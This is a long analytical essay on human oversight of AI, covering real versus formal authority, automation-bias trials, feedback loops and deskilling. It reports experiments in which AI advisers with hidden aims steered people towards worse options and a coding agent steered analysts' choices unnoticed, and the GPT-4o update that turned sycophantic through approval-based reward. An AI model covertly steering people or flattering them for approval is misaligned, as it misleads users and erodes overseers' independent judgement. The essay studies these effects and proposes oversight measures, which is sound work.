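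Such a trial has to be large. The hospital would need about 6,700 scans in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5 to 4 per cent. Detecting a fall from 50 to 40 per cent would take fewer than 400 in each group, which is one reason researchers like to test doctors on unusually hard cases.

A court could not copy this design in full, because it cannot learn what a detained defendant would have done if released. It could still randomise whether judges see the scores, as Dane County did. The method of Ben-Michael and colleagues would then give a single estimate of the effect of showing the scores, and a range for how much better or worse the algorithm would do alone.

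The result would apply only to the version tested. A new version might make fewer errors on its own, or make errors that radiologists find harder to spot, so the hospital would have to compare the program alone with the team again after each major update.

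## Whether the person with the final say really decides

A radiologist can improve on a program's results only if she sometimes overrides them for a good reason. When she signs a report that agrees with the program, her signature doesn't show whether she studied the scan and reached the same conclusion or simply accepted the answer already on her screen. Economists have explained how people can keep the right to decide but lose control of the decision, and two experiments published in late 2026 measured how much an AI can sway the people who have the final say.

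### Formal and real authority

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole set out the theory in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). In their model, a boss and a subordinate have to choose a project, and the boss has formal authority, the right to decide. Some projects would be disastrous, and finding out which ones takes effort. A boss who has investigated picks the project she prefers. A boss who knows nothing does better to accept an informed subordinate's proposal than to pick blindly, provided the two want roughly the same things. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the boss could have refused.

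How often each of them really decides depends on how often each is informed:

boss really decides = E

subordinate really decides = (1 − E) × e

Here E is the boss's chance of finding out which projects are good, and e is the subordinate's. The boss could equally be a radiologist and the subordinate a program. If she studies one scan in five closely enough to reach her own conclusion, and the program gives a usable answer on 90 per cent of scans, she really decides 20 per cent of cases and the program decides 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9), although she signs all of them.

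A boss may accept this knowingly, because her time is limited and the subordinate's knowledge is useful, but it becomes dangerous when the better-informed party has a different aim. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues gave some AI advisers the hidden aim of steering people towards a worse option. The 233 participants, who were free to ignore the advice, rated the options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an adviser. The advisers with a hidden aim multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight, yet between 76 and 87 per cent of participants called them helpful.

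### When a better AI makes people work less

Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans extended the theory to AI in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In their model, an organisation decides whether a worker or an AI has authority, and how reliable to make the AI. The AI's choices fit the organisation's aims better than the worker's do, but the worker can discover useful things by making an effort. That effort achieves less the more often the AI finds the answer anyway.

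An example much cruder than their model shows the effect. Suppose the worker and the AI look for the right answer separately, and the decision is right if either finds it. The worker's effort makes a difference only when the AI fails, so suppose the worker tries less hard as the AI improves:

worker's chance of finding the answer = 0.8 × (1 − AI's chance)

| AI's chance of finding the answer | Worker's chance | Chance of a right decision |
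|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 40% | 70% |
| 80% | 16% | 83% |
| 95% | 4% | 95% |

A mediocre AI makes this organisation worse off because the worker's effort falls by more than the AI can make up for. It would do better with no AI or with a much more reliable one. Athey and colleagues found that an organisation that needs its workers' effort is more likely to give them authority and to invest less in the AI's reliability, and may even adopt a biased AI. Authority encourages effort because workers can use what they learn. A biased AI can also encourage effort, because a worker who expects to dislike its choice has more reason to look for a better one. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) summarises the result as showing that a firm may resist delegating to an AI even when the AI is more accurate.

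There is some evidence that people do ease off. In Bentegeac and colleagues' trial, kidney specialists who knew that GPT-5's suggestions were coming did much worse on their first answers than doctors who had no AI. But the argument for holding back a better AI becomes weaker as the AI approaches perfection. In the last row of the table, the worker adds only 0.2 percentage points, so an organisation would gain little by weakening the AI to make the worker try harder. A hospital would also struggle to explain to a patient why it chose a worse program to keep its radiologists alert. It could instead try to keep them working by checking their own accuracy.

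### Coin flips inside an analysis

In October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?* reported a trial that measured real authority directly. Fifty professional analysts, all experienced in working out cause and effect from data, did a realistic piece of work with Anthropic's agent Claude Code. The trial tested the usual assumption, described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), that an expert who delegates the coding still decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

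Each analyst advised the board of a fictional farming cooperative on whether to extend or close a scheme that offered members subsidised advice on running their farms. The board would extend the scheme if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent. The analysts had to make four choices on which competent people could reasonably differ.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
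| What counts as productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield for each unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time in farms that joined and farms that did not | Compare the farms directly and adjust for their differences |
| Which farms to cover | Those that joined the scheme | The whole membership |
| How to weight farms | Equally | By how much they produce |

These choices could determine the answer. Suppose 80 small farms gained 1 per cent each, and 20 large farms, which grow 60 per cent of the crop, gained 6 per cent each. The average gain is 2 per cent if all farms count equally and 4 per cent if they are weighted by production. Both figures are correct, but the board would close the scheme if given the first and extend it if given the second.

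For each of the four decisions and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. An instruction hidden from the analysts told the agent to make an honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way.

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. A coin flip had determined that option, so the agreement could not have come from the agent and the analysts reading the evidence the same way. An agent with no influence would have matched the analysts about half the time. Reversing the agent's preference changed the share of analysts who chose a given option by 72 percentage points.

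Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that when an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60 per cent of the time. The agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77 per cent of decisions, and in 39 per cent the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

The agent's preference for extending or closing the scheme had a smaller and less certain effect on the final recommendation. It moved the recommendation by 17 percentage points, which was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.069). But the agent had already influenced the recommendation through the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips on those choices alone correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or close, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing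 the more common one. An analyst who rejected the agent's conclusion could still arrive at the same one by accepting the agent's way of measuring productivity.

The analysts' own accounts gave little sign of this. Slightly more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. They did remember most of their decisions accurately. An older experiment without AI, described by The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, found something similar. Estate agents relied on manipulated asking prices as heavily as students did but, unlike the students, who admitted it, they largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

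This complicates the evidence from Claude Code's usage records, which attribute each decision to whoever appears to have made it and, on that basis, attribute about 70 per cent of planning decisions to users. In the trial, a coin had in effect settled many decisions that an observer would have attributed to the analyst.

### Fewer mistakes, but whose judgement?

The agent also improved the analysts' work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious errors of method or coding in 6 per cent of the analyses done with the agent and 55 per cent of those done without it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. A cooperative that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence might therefore get analyses that were more independent but more often wrong.

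The error comparison was not randomised. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) reports that the researchers recruited 61 analysts, of whom 11 chose to work without AI. In that group, 55 per cent is six people. The 11 may have differed from the rest in skill or care, so the trial cannot establish how much of the gap the agent caused.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports a less favourable result. Twenty professionals thought aloud while using an agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often divided the task into parts and checked the agent's output closely, and they finished less as a result. The study compares people who delegated different amounts, while the error figures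 in Anthropic's trial compare people with and without an agent. Both results could be right if an agent prevents many coding errors but the people who rely on it most miss the errors it makes.

Cornelißen lists several limits that Herdagdelen and colleagues acknowledge in their trial. The agent had been told to argue for one side, and the trial used only one task, with artificial data. The analysts knew the methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had begun. The analysts also had little to lose if a fictional cooperative made a poor decision, so real advisers might resist more.

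An agent without such an instruction still favours some options. When the researchers ran one, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. Ordinary agents therefore have this influence too, and the coin flips made it possible to measure it by varying its direction.

### Following wrong advice

Both options were defensible in the analyst trial, so following the agent was not a mistake. Automation bias is easier to identify when the machine's suggestion is wrong. Researchers first studied it mainly in aircraft cockpits. In one flight simulator experiment, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine shut it down, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would not.

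In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale that runs from normal to highly suspicious of cancer. Each image came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

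| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. The comparison does not show how they would have rated the same 12 images without a suggestion, and some of those images may have been hard. Sánchez therefore treats such evidence as a warning sign that does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. He also cites a trial in which wrong AI advice misled physicians who had been trained in how AI works.

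A program can also work well at first and then fail, for example after a software fault or a change in the patients it sees. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice. The paper calls its 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. They had been told that the AI was 96 per cent accurate in earlier tests.

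In fact the researchers controlled its accuracy, which was 90 per cent in the first ten recordings, then fell to 60, 50 and finally 0 per cent. In the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was badly wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81.5 per cent in the first block to 58.3 per cent in the last. They were less accurate than the AI while it worked well and more accurate once it failed, so they did correct some of its errors. But on a yes-or-no question, anyone who notices that an AI is always wrong can get every answer right by doing the opposite. The participants still agreed with the AI in about 42 per cent of the last ten cases. Only six of the 48 said afterwards, without prompting, that it had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

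Half the participants had to classify each sound themselves before seeing the AI's answer, and could then revise their own. Their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly as the AI got worse. In the last three blocks, however, participants using the AI were less accurate than this unaided baseline.

The trial probably exaggerates some difficulties, because real programs seldom fail so completely and a doctor with a patient in the room has more information than a recording provides. It probably understates others, because the participants were in a quiet room with nothing else to do, while a doctor on a ward has interruptions and time pressure and may check less carefully after approving many correct outputs.

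### When deference is justified

Following an AI is not always a bias. A person who knows that a program is better than they are at a certain kind of case has good reason to accept its answer. For a yes-or-no question on which the two parties' errors are unrelated, there is a simple formula for who is likelier to be right when they disagree:

chance the AI is right = a × (1 − h) ÷ [a × (1 − h) + h × (1 − a)]

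Here a is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's. Suppose a doctor is right about 80 per cent of heart sounds. If the AI is right 96 per cent of the time, as the participants had been told, it will be right in about 86 per cent of disagreements, and the doctor should usually give way. If its accuracy has fallen to 60 per cent, it will be right in only 27 per cent of them, and a habit of giving way will do harm. The doctor cannot tell from a single case which situation they are in.

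The doctor can get some idea of the AI's accuracy from how often they disagree. On the same assumptions, the doctor would disagree with the AI on 26 per cent of cases when it was 90 per cent accurate, 44 per cent when it was 60 per cent accurate and 80 per cent when it was always wrong. But frequent disagreement could also mean that the doctor is making more mistakes than usual. Participants in the heart-sound trial seem to have leaned towards that explanation. Their confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, although those answers were no less accurate than before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led participants to question themselves instead of the AI.

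Part of what looks like automation bias in that trial may therefore have been a reasonable inference from an outdated number. Deference becomes bias when someone keeps deferring after seeing good evidence that the advice is wrong. A radiologist whose deference is justified relies on the program less for blurred scans if it is known to fail on them, and even less when she can see a bleed that it has missed, while a radiologist with automation bias relies on it just as much in all these cases.

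The overall rate of agreement doesn't show whether someone is checking the program's suggestions or simply approving them, because even a careful checker will nearly always agree with an excellent program. Frequent disagreement doesn't prove good judgement either. Toma and Yusupov point out that physicians also often dismiss correct suggestions in favour of their first impression.

Neither label fits the analysts well. An analyst who has no preference between two sound methods loses nothing by taking a suggestion. The problem is that the board thinks it has paid for an expert's view on how to measure productivity, when the agent chose the measure. If the board would have wanted to discuss that choice, it needs to know that nobody discussed it.

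### Which remedies help

The most popular remedy is for people to form a view before they see the AI's, but the heart-sound trial is evidence against it. Participants who answered first were no more accurate overall than those who saw the AI's answer first, and in the last block they were less accurate, at 52.1 against 64.6 per cent. The trial had only 24 people in each group and the result was the opposite of what the researchers expected, so it is weak evidence that answering first does harm. It is better evidence that the benefit is too small to rely on. The analysts who switched sides when the agent contradicted them had also formed a view first.

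But recording doctors' first answers also lets a hospital see whether their final answers are better or worse, and watch for a rise in disagreements with the AI that no individual doctor would notice. The hospital could also prevent doctors from revising their first answers, and send disagreements to a colleague who has seen neither opinion. This takes more time, but it may help preserve skills that doctors could lose if they always start from the AI's answer.

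Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own, but their trial tested neither idea. Earlier experiments with similar displays had mixed results. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, showing evidence for and against every answer worked best only when the AI performed poorly. Shi and colleagues' raters became worse at correcting the AI after reading its arguments for three answers. A single AI that argues both sides also still chooses which considerations to mention.

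For an analysis like the cooperative's, it may be better to run the alternatives than to argue about them. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, says that before signing an analysis he wants to be able to explain how its conclusions might change under the alternatives. Four choices with two options each give only 16 combinations, and an agent can run them all. If 15 of them show a gain above the board's threshold, the conclusion hardly depends on the choices. If eight do, the board can see that it has to decide what it means by productivity. Running the combinations does not help with options that neither the agent nor the analyst thought of.

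Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, proposes that any executive who relies on human oversight should mix known errors into the work and count how many the reviewers find. Airports already do this by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the measured detection rate is 80 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67 to 89 per cent. The organisation has to remove every planted error before it can do damage. Reviewers may also catch obvious planted errors but miss the subtle ones that the AI really makes.

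Planted errors also cannot test judgement calls, where neither answer is wrong. An organisation could test those by copying the coin flip. In a random sample of cases it would vary which defensible option the AI favours, then calculate:

AI's influence = share choosing option A when the AI favours A − share choosing A when it favours B

A result near zero would mean that people make up their own minds, and one near 100 points would mean that the AI decides. The analysts' result of 72 points was much closer to 100. Reviewers would need to know that such tests take place, though not when, or they could fairly complain of being deceived.

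Another remedy, suggested by Aghion and Tirole's theory, is to give the person information that does not come from the AI. Someone who knows only what the AI reports must either accept its answer or guess. A radiologist can compare the AI's answer with the patient's history, an earlier scan or a blood test result if these are available. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, evidence shown without the AI's verdict helped people, though not in a later round. People also need time to use the information, according to a commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*.

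This remedy seems the most promising because it changes what the person knows instead of asking them to be more sceptical. But it works only where independent information exists and someone can use it well. Such cases may become rarer as AI systems read more of the patient's file.

### Many signatures, one model

Organisations often guard against one person's mistake by asking several people to approve a decision. This works if they judge independently, but if they all consult the same AI, their approvals may largely repeat its recommendation.

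Suppose five analysts choose between two equally defensible methods. If each tossed a coin, all five would agree about 6 per cent of the time. If all five use an AI agent that recommends the same method, and each follows the recommendation 86 per cent of the time, they will all choose that method 47 per cent of the time (0.86⁵). A manager who sees five experts agree could reasonably conclude that the method is clearly better, even though the data favour neither.

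Statisticians have a formula for how many independent opinions a group of equally related ones is worth:

independent opinions = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Here n is the number of people and r is the correlation between their choices. If each person follows a shared preference 86 per cent of the time, r is about 0.52. Ten such analysts are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more would never bring that figure to two. The trial used separate coin flips for each analyst, so it did not test a group like this. But a real group could easily be like this if agents that run without instructions nearly always prefer the same options.

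According to IT之家, Herdagdelen and colleagues warn that widespread use of one model could produce a false consensus and make reviews of AI safety less independent. A researcher who uses an AI to help check that same AI's behaviour may adopt its suggestions about what to measure.

Using different models may spread the risk. *150 claude agents same data different results*, a blog post, describes an experiment in which AI agents analysed the same financial data. For one question, every agent built on one version of Claude chose the same type of measure, while 87 per cent of those built on another version chose a different type. An organisation that gave its analysts different models would at least learn that there was a choice to make. But it could not assume that the models would make different mistakes, because the errors of different models are often correlated.

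It could also ask one analyst to work from the raw data without any AI. If that analyst's work were as sound as the others', it would add more independent judgement than any number of extra colleagues using the shared agent. The error rates in Anthropic's trial suggest that someone should check the code.

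## Whether human corrections improve the AI, and what happens to human skill

A reviewer who rarely changes an AI's answers may still be worth having if those few corrections improve the next version of the AI, because each one would then help with later cases as well as the current one. But the corrections have to be good enough to learn from, and reviewers have to stay skilled at the work.

### How a correction reaches the next version

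Suppose a program rates a head scan as clear, the radiologist reports a small bleed, and another scan the next day confirms the bleed. The hospital logs the program's output, the radiologist's decision and the later outcome. Developers then turn this record into training data, which can take the form of a label that gives the right answer for the case (here, "bleed") or a preference that marks one of two outputs as better. Preferences suit work such as report writing, where many answers are acceptable.

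With enough records, developers can retrain the program or change its alarm threshold. If most of the missed bleeds scored just below the threshold, lowering it would catch them but also cause more false alarms. The developers test the new version on cases they did not use for training and release it if it does better. The hospital then starts logging again.

*Trace2Policy* (2026) describes using human corrections to revise the rules of an AI system that audits waybills, the documents that accompany shipments. The AI supplies a reference answer, and human auditors still review every case. Software groups similar errors, and a group of five triggers a revision that usually changes one or two rules. A test on past cases then checks that the change has not broken anything. As accuracy improves, cases on which the AI is confident can skip human review, which saves work but means those cases no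 longer produce corrections. If auditors see the reference answer before they decide, some of their agreement with it may be automation bias.

### What each arrangement records

| Arrangement | What the log can contain | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | The advice, the final decision and any override | The answer the person would have given alone |
| Assistant | Interruptions, rejected plans, reversed changes and the final acceptance | A judgement on each step the person did not look at |
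| Validator | The output before and after the check | Any sign of how carefully the person read what they approved |
| Deferral | One party's answer to each case | The other party's answer to the same case |

An edit is often the most useful of these records, because it shows both what a person rejected and what they replaced it with. But people also edit to suit their own taste. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) describes a system that writes notes for customer-support staff and logs each note before and after they edit it. A language model and human reviewers compare the two versions, and only clear improvements go into the training data.

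A click alone gives the developer much less information. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, radiologists could press a button to agree or disagree with the AI, and the developer received the results. The developer cannot tell from a "disagree" which part of the output was wrong, or whether the radiologist was right.

Approvals are usually the most common record of human review and the least informative. Suppose an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, and its validator catches 40 per cent of its errors but wrongly changes 1 per cent of its correct outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, the validator approves 951, of which 891 are right. An approved output is therefore about 94 per cent likely to be right, only slightly more than the 90 per cent for an unreviewed one. The validator overrides the other 49, and 40 of those overrides correct an error.

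If the AI were wrong only 1 per cent of the time, the same validator's overrides would mostly add mistakes to the training data, because only four of about 14 would correct an error.

### Where corrections have helped

The clearest gains come from customer support, where staff can say what was wrong with an answer while still dealing with the customer. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025), support workers said which of two AI-suggested replies they preferred, whether they would use it, which of the documents behind it were relevant, and what information was missing.

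Developers used these records to retrain the system. The retrained system's search placed 70.8 per cent of the relevant documents among its first 75 results, up from 63.4 per cent. Evaluators preferred the retrained system's replies in 60 per cent of comparisons and the old system's in 33 per cent. Staff also adopted its suggestions 4.5 per cent more often. The improvement in search is the best evidence of the three, because the other two measure how much people liked the replies. Annotations made during live work agreed with one another more often than annotations made separately, and improved search more.

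Complaints can help developers even when there are few of them. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) describes how NVIDIA collected 495 negative examples in three months from an internal assistant that serves more than 30,000 employees. NVIDIA used them to find faults in how the assistant routed questions and looked up documents. It then replaced the large model that routed questions with a specially trained one about a tenth of the size, which chose correctly 96 per cent of the time and cut the delay by 70 per cent. But users can only complain about errors they notice, so this method is poor at finding convincing ones.

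In both companies, the people giving feedback could often judge an answer quickly, and a bad answer did limited harm. Loan decisions and readings of medical scans are harder to judge, because the correct answer may not be known for years, if ever.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Feedback corrects some of the AI's errors but not others, because some decisions prevent anyone from observing the outcome, a problem known as selective labels. For example, a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so it doesn't find out which rejected applicants would have repaid.

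Suppose a bank lends when its program puts the chance of default below 20 per cent. For one group of applicants, the program predicts 10 per cent when the true rate is 30 per cent. The bank lends to them, sees the defaults and retrains the program. For another group, the program predicts 30 per cent when the true rate is 10 per cent. The bank refuses them all, so nothing in its records contradicts the prediction. After several rounds of retraining, the program may be very accurate for the people the bank lends to and still be wrong about the people it refuses.

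Loan officers who override an AI's refusals supply some of the missing data on whether refused applicants would repay. But an officer picks the refused applicants who look safest, perhaps because of something they said in an interview. If those applicants repay, that doesn't show that the others would have.

A bank could instead make small loans to a random sample of the people its program would refuse. If five out of 50 defaulted, the true rate for the group could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 22 per cent, which would rule out the program's prediction of 30 per cent. The bank would have to accept the losses, and it could expect 15 defaults if the program were right. A court cannot run the same test by releasing dangerous defendants at random.

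### Errors that come back as correct answers

When a validator misses an error, the log records the AI's wrong answer as approved. Take the AI that is right 90 per cent of the time and the validator who catches 40 per cent of its errors, and suppose for simplicity that the validator never changes a correct output. In 1,000 cases the AI makes 100 errors. The validator catches 40 and approves the other 60, so the AI appears to be 96 per cent accurate:

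apparent accuracy = 1 − (AI's error rate × share of errors caught)

By this measure, a worse validator makes the AI look better. If the validator tires and catches only 20 per cent of the errors, apparent accuracy rises to 98 per cent although the AI has not changed.

Retraining makes this worse, because the 60 missed errors go back into the training data as correct answers. Most of them are likely to be subtle. If half of the AI's errors are obvious, and the validator catches 70 per cent of those but only 10 per cent of the rest, then 45 of the 60 missed errors are subtle.

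| Type of error | Made by the AI | Caught | Fed back as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Subtle | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Suppose retraining removes all the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. The new version makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and the validator catches five. The AI's accuracy has risen from 90 to 95 per cent, but its recorded accuracy is now 99.5 per cent. A manager could reasonably conclude from that record that nobody needs to check the AI any more.

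An organisation that knows what share of the AI's errors its reviewers catch can calculate the true error rate by dividing the override rate by that share. If reviewers override 4 per cent of cases and catch 40 per cent of errors, the implied error rate is 10 per cent. The organisation can measure the catch rate by planting errors for reviewers to find, if those errors are realistic enough.

### When approval becomes the goal

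In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer responses that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

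The tests before release did not stop it. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, while some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. In its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to test for sycophancy before a release and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block one, even when user trials look good.

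The user trial was a weak safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If people reward a model for agreeing with them, they will probably also like it in a trial. The testers were useful because they judged the model by a different standard. However, the case doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI said only that each change may have played a part.

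### Raters who give the same work a different score

Even careful, honest feedback can mislead if the same person would give a different answer next month. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) tested whether 63 researchers at Duke University would rate the same idea differently later. Each rated six research ideas written by an AI and one written by people, on a scale from 0 to 10. Typically about three weeks later, they rated six other AI ideas and, without warning, the same human idea again.

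The two scores for the repeated idea often differed. Their reliability was 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The researchers estimated that one person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that that person's opinion had changed.

Between the two rounds, the researchers adjusted an AI evaluator to match the first set of ratings and used it to choose the second set of AI ideas. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, which looks like progress. But the score of the repeated human idea had risen by 0.44 points, although not a word of it had changed. The gain after correcting for this is:

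corrected gain = change in score for the AI's work − change in score for the repeated item

That gives about −0.15, so the apparent improvement disappears.

The study does not establish that the scientists became more generous. The rise of 0.44 could be due to chance, and so could the corrected result, which is compatible with anything from a loss of 0.77 points to a gain of 0.45. On average, nearly three of the six AI ideas were the same in both rounds, which left little room for improvement. The study is much better evidence that individual ratings are noisy than that standards move in one direction. The weight the scientists gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly.

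Zhang and colleagues recommend including repeated items in every round of ratings. A company that retrains its AI on staff ratings could do this with little extra work. Several repeated items per person would be better than one, because the score from a single item varies so much.

### Better evidence for retraining

A blind second label comes from someone who has seen neither the AI's output nor the first person's decision. It is the most direct way to find errors that a reviewer approved because the AI's answer looked right. Labelling everything twice would use up most of the time the AI saves, so an organisation would label only a random sample twice.

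The sample has to include approvals. Organisations tend to investigate overrides and complaints, but in the earlier example all 60 missed errors are among the 960 approved outputs. A random audit of 100 approvals would include about six of these errors. An audit of only the cases where the AI's confidence was low could miss errors it made with high confidence.

Two people can also overlook the same error. Suppose two validators, each with the catch rates in the table, separately check all 1,000 outputs. Each finds 40 errors, and about 25 of those are on both lists. Statisticians estimate the total number of errors by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap, which gives 64 (40 × 40 ÷ 25). This is lower than the true total of 100 because both validators miss most of the subtle errors. A second label helps most when it comes from someone with different information, such as a specialist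 or a doctor who has a later scan.

Real outcomes, where they are available, avoid this problem. A support team can record whether the customer came back with the same complaint, which is better evidence than whether a colleague liked the reply. But a developer who waits two years for interval cancers may be retraining a program the hospital has already replaced. Outcomes can also depend on the decision itself. If a doctor treats a patient because of a false alarm and the patient stays well, the case looks like a success in the records.

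A practical loop would therefore use blind labels for quick feedback and later check them against outcomes. Approvals can still help find cases worth examining, but they shouldn't count as proof that the AI was right.

### Bainbridge's ironies

All of these remedies depend on people who can still recognise a wrong answer. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation takes away the practice that maintains this skill. She wrote mainly about industrial control rooms, where a computer ran the process and an operator watched it and took over when something went wrong.

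Skills decay without use, so an expert operator who has spent years watching a computer run a process may behave like a beginner when taking over. Beginners overshoot and have to correct, while experienced operators adjust the process with a few smooth actions. People usually take over because something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than normal. They also need to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

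Watching the system is no easier. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making them write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy a number without noticing what it is. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it can hardly expect the operator to judge whether each decision is right.

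She thought the problem might not show in the first generation of overseers, because they had learned by running the process themselves. Their successors would not have that experience. Her remedies included having operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impossible. The most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get so little practice from real failures. She also warned against making a system fail on purpose to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it. Planting errors without telling reviewers could have the same effect.

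Her argument applies most directly to jobs in which a person may have to take over. For example, a hospital that could stop using a program for a day needs its radiologists to keep their skills. If a computer can do a task reliably and another can check it, losing the skill may matter no more than losing the ability to do long division.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Colonoscopy offers a direct test of whether experts lose skill, because doctors often work both with and without AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using a growth-spotting program in late 2021. The centres then switched the program on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the program was introduced with those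 done without AI in the three months after.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one precancerous growth, or adenoma, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without it. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained statistically significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less focused and less motivated when they work without it.

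The comparison was not randomised. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for patients from the waiting list and did almost twice as many colonoscopies as before. Those patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. It is also hard to explain why the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients with the AI on, no higher than their earlier rate without it. If lost skill alone explained the results, the AI should have more than made up for it. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Sánchez searched for direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI and found it only in this study.

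A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often a doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
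|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once it was removed, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary.

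The Norwegian result does not rule out a fall of up to about 5 percentage points among the experienced doctors, which is nearly as large as the fall in Poland. AI had not improved these doctors' results, so they may never have come to rely on it. Three of the inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Together, the two studies justify measuring how doctors perform without AI after a hospital introduces it, but they don't establish that unaided performance will fall.

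### Learning to program with AI

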